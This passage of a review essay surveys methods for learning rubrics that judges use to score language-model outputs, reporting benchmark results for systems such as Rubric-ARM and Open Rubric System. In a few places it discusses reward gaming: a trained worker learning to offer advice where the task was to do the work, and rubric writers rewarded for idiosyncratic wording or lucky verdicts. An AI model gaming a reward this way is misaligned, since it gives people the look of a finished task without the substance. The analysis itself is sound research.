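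Accuracy on RubricBench depended heavily on how the model found criteria. It fell to 73.5% when the model described good answers instead of contrasting two answers. It also fell, to 79.7%, when the judge scored answers one at a time.

The learned and human-written rubrics were equally accurate, but they mostly made mistakes on different pairs. Each was wrong on about 17% of pairs, and exactly one of them was right on 26.8%. Both were wrong on 3.7%, compared with the 2.9% expected if their mistakes were independent. The learned criteria therefore did not simply duplicate the human ones.

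The selected criteria also seem to predict preferences better than they explain them. Of 45,693 selections on RubricBench, only 32 were criteria about code and two were criteria about science and mathematics, yet accuracy was 83.4% on code and 82.4% on science and mathematics. About a third of the selections were safety criteria, many of them about whether a refusal is clear, which few developers would give as a reason for preferring a piece of code. General criteria such as accuracy may explain some of the success. The counts also need caution, because selecting six criteria for each pair would give a total of only 6,882, not 45,693.

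In one failure, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, and the system ranked a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten text because its criteria rewarded bullet points and coherence. The human-written rubric required the revised text. Sun and colleagues found that their bank of criteria had none for whether an answer does the task at all. A worker trained on these criteria might learn to give advice about a market study instead of writing one.

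### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

The bank in Support Vector Rubrics is fixed after training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, which has a judge and a model trained to write a new rubric for each request. Both are based on Qwen3-8B.

After both models have learned the basics by imitation, training alternates between them, because neither would have a stable target if both changed at once. First the writer stays fixed, and the judge earns one reward when its verdict on a pair of answers matches the recorded preference and another for addressing every criterion. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer earns a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer and 0 otherwise.

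Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% across ten sets of comparisons, while a similar pair of models trained only by imitation averaged 70.1% and the untrained model averaged 58.9%. Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4%, which suggests that the writer learns little from an unreliable judge.

Xu and colleagues also used the system to label pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same worker that Viswanathan and colleagues trained with checklists. The table adds Xu and colleagues' results to some of the earlier ones.

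| Scorer used in training | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original worker) | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklist, not fitted to preferences | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric models trained by imitation | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 83.7 | 59.5 | 42.5 |

Rubric-ARM beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, which the unfitted checklist did not. Most of the other methods' scores come from earlier papers, so differences in training data may explain part of the gap. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the worker averaged 55.4 when trained with Rubric-ARM and 52.3 when trained with RM-R1, a generative reward model.

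A learned rubric can state the actual reason one answer is better than another. When a user asked whether a thumb war is violent, Rubric-ARM's first criterion was that the answer must address thumb wars, and its judge chose the correct answer. Two other judge models failed to do so because they treated the question as being about armed conflict.

However, the writer's reward depends only on the final verdict, so a rubric that reaches the right verdict by luck gets the same reward as one that identifies the decisive difference. The writer and the judge could also come to rely on wording that works for this judge but means little to a person. Sun and colleagues, a competing team, found some evidence of such fragility when they tested Rubric-ARM on RubricBench. It chose correctly 48.6% of the time, slightly below chance. Giving its rubrics to a stronger judge raised accuracy to only 52.0%, less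 than that judge achieved with no rubric. The test pairs were meant to be misleading, but a trained worker also tends to produce misleading outputs.

### Rubrics for research reports

The work closest to the heat-pump study is *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Three experts with at least a master's degree compared each pair, and the majority chose the preferred report. The team had removed clearly bad reports beforehand, so the choices were difficult.

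A model reads the research question and writes a weighted rubric without seeing any report. A judge then rates two reports from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The rubric scores +1 if the preferred report has the higher weighted average and −1 otherwise. A language model can also add points for the rubric's coherence and coverage, and a point is deducted if a program can't read the rubric's format.

| Method | Agreement with experts' majority |
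|---|---|
| One general rubric, written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 scoring each report without a rubric | 60.3% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B rubrics, trained to imitate GPT-5's | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-30B rubrics, trained on preferences | 64.8% |
| Same, with the extra reward for rubric quality | 65.7% |

A general rubric predicted the experts' preferences no better than chance. The rubrics GPT-5 wrote for each question did much better, but barely beat GPT-5 scoring the reports without a rubric. Training on preferences added four to five percentage points. The test set had about 565 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about two points and the last two rows are effectively equal. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on the same comparisons, so a single-number estimator might have predicted the experts' preferences just as well.

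The practical upper limit may be higher than the 71.4% that Lv, Zhou and colleagues use, which is the rate at which two experts agreed. The correct answer in the test is the majority of three votes, which can be more reliable than a single vote. If all pairs were equally difficult, a scorer that always picked the report most experts would prefer would match the majority 92% of the time. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 71%. The agreement figures fit both cases, so the room for improvement could be 6 points or 26.

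The team then used the rubrics to train a research agent. Training raised its score on a benchmark of research reports from 41.8 to 49.3, while training with rubrics written by GPT-5 raised it to 43.4. This advantage is much larger than one would expect from the five-point difference in accuracy. Language models graded the reports, so it is still untested which trained agent's reports experts would prefer.

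The experiment gives little evidence about the individual criteria, because the researchers measured how well whole rubrics worked and did not audit every criterion. If a rubric has ten criteria and one of them decides the result, all ten share the reward. The extra reward for coherence and coverage makes a rubric look more sensible, but the model that awards it is given only the question and the rubric, not the experts' preferences.

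### Writing the criteria after seeing both outputs

A rubric written in advance can miss the difference that matters between two outputs. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a judge first list how the outputs differ and then write weighted criteria for those differences. The system learns the judge's instructions for writing criteria. A search program edits the instructions and keeps the versions that agree best with people's choices on about 2,000 pairs.

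This is a rare comparison between a rubric method and a reward model built on the same base model, Qwen3-8B. The reward model learned from 26 million comparisons.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Rubric system |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| PPE Preference (Chinese) | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 89.5 |
| Average | 77.6 | 82.6 |

The rubric system made its large gains on tests of subtle errors and complex reasoning. On PPE, it was slightly worse at predicting what people preferred. It also used more computing time because the judge reasoned about every pair in both orders.

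With a much larger judge, searching for better instructions raised accuracy on PPE from 74.6% to 82.3%. Criteria written from the request alone reached only 75.5%, so seeing the outputs accounted for much of the benefit. In reinforcement learning with the larger judge, the worker averaged 71.3 across five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 when a reward model supplied the reward. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark.

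Criteria written after the fact are harder to trust as explanations, because a judge that already prefers one study can choose criteria that favor it. Jia and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping people's choices out of the step that writes the criteria, but the judge still sees both outputs. The head of strategy also wouldn't have a single standard to approve. Her five studies form ten pairs, so she could end up with ten different rubrics and circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

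### Learning how to combine several judges

A simpler approach keeps the criteria fixed and learns only how to combine the scores. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten prompted judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. One of their models fits a curve to each judge's score and adds the results:

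predicted preference = b + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f₁₀(s₁₀)

This has the same form as Debreu's sum. A small neural network, which can also learn how the qualities interact, served as the alternative.

The additive model explained 57.5% of the variation in preference scores and the network 57.8%, so interactions added almost nothing. The plain average of the ten judges explained 49.8%, and rescaling that average with linear regression raised the figure to 54.4%. This rescaling doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher, so more than half of the models' gain over the plain average would make no difference to someone choosing an output.

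The preferences came from a language model rather than from people. It played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and each answer was rated by just one of them. When the target was the average of all 14 characters' ratings, the additive model explained 69.5% of the variation. Part of the original difficulty was therefore that the additive model had no information about which character had given each rating.

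The curves are easy to inspect, but Sprejer and colleagues rank the judges by statistical significance, which measures confidence that an effect exists, not its size. Truthfulness ranked near the top and honesty near the bottom. The characters may still have cared about honesty, because when two judges give similar scores, a model can use one in place of the other. Similarly, harmlessness may have ranked low because the data lacked harmful answers.

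### Rubrics for one person

Most of these methods learn what annotators prefer as a group, but the head of strategy is one person, and she may have compared only a few studies. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to learn a person's standards from their writing in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*. A model proposes criteria and drops those that the person's earlier texts don't consistently meet. It earns a reward when the person's own text scores higher than language models' imitations of it.

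The contrast with imitations was essential. When the researchers rewarded criteria only for fitting the person's text, nearly every product review met them, whether a person or a model had written it. With the contrast, one version of the method produced criteria that 84.8% of people's own Reddit posts met in full, compared with 77.0% for the best imitations. For product reviews, the figures were 93.1% and 90.5%.

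A person's writing is also only indirect evidence of what she wants from others. A model could learn from the head of strategy's old memos that she writes short paragraphs and puts the conclusion first, but not how much she minds a missing source in an analyst's spreadsheet. She would have to say that herself or show it by choosing between studies.
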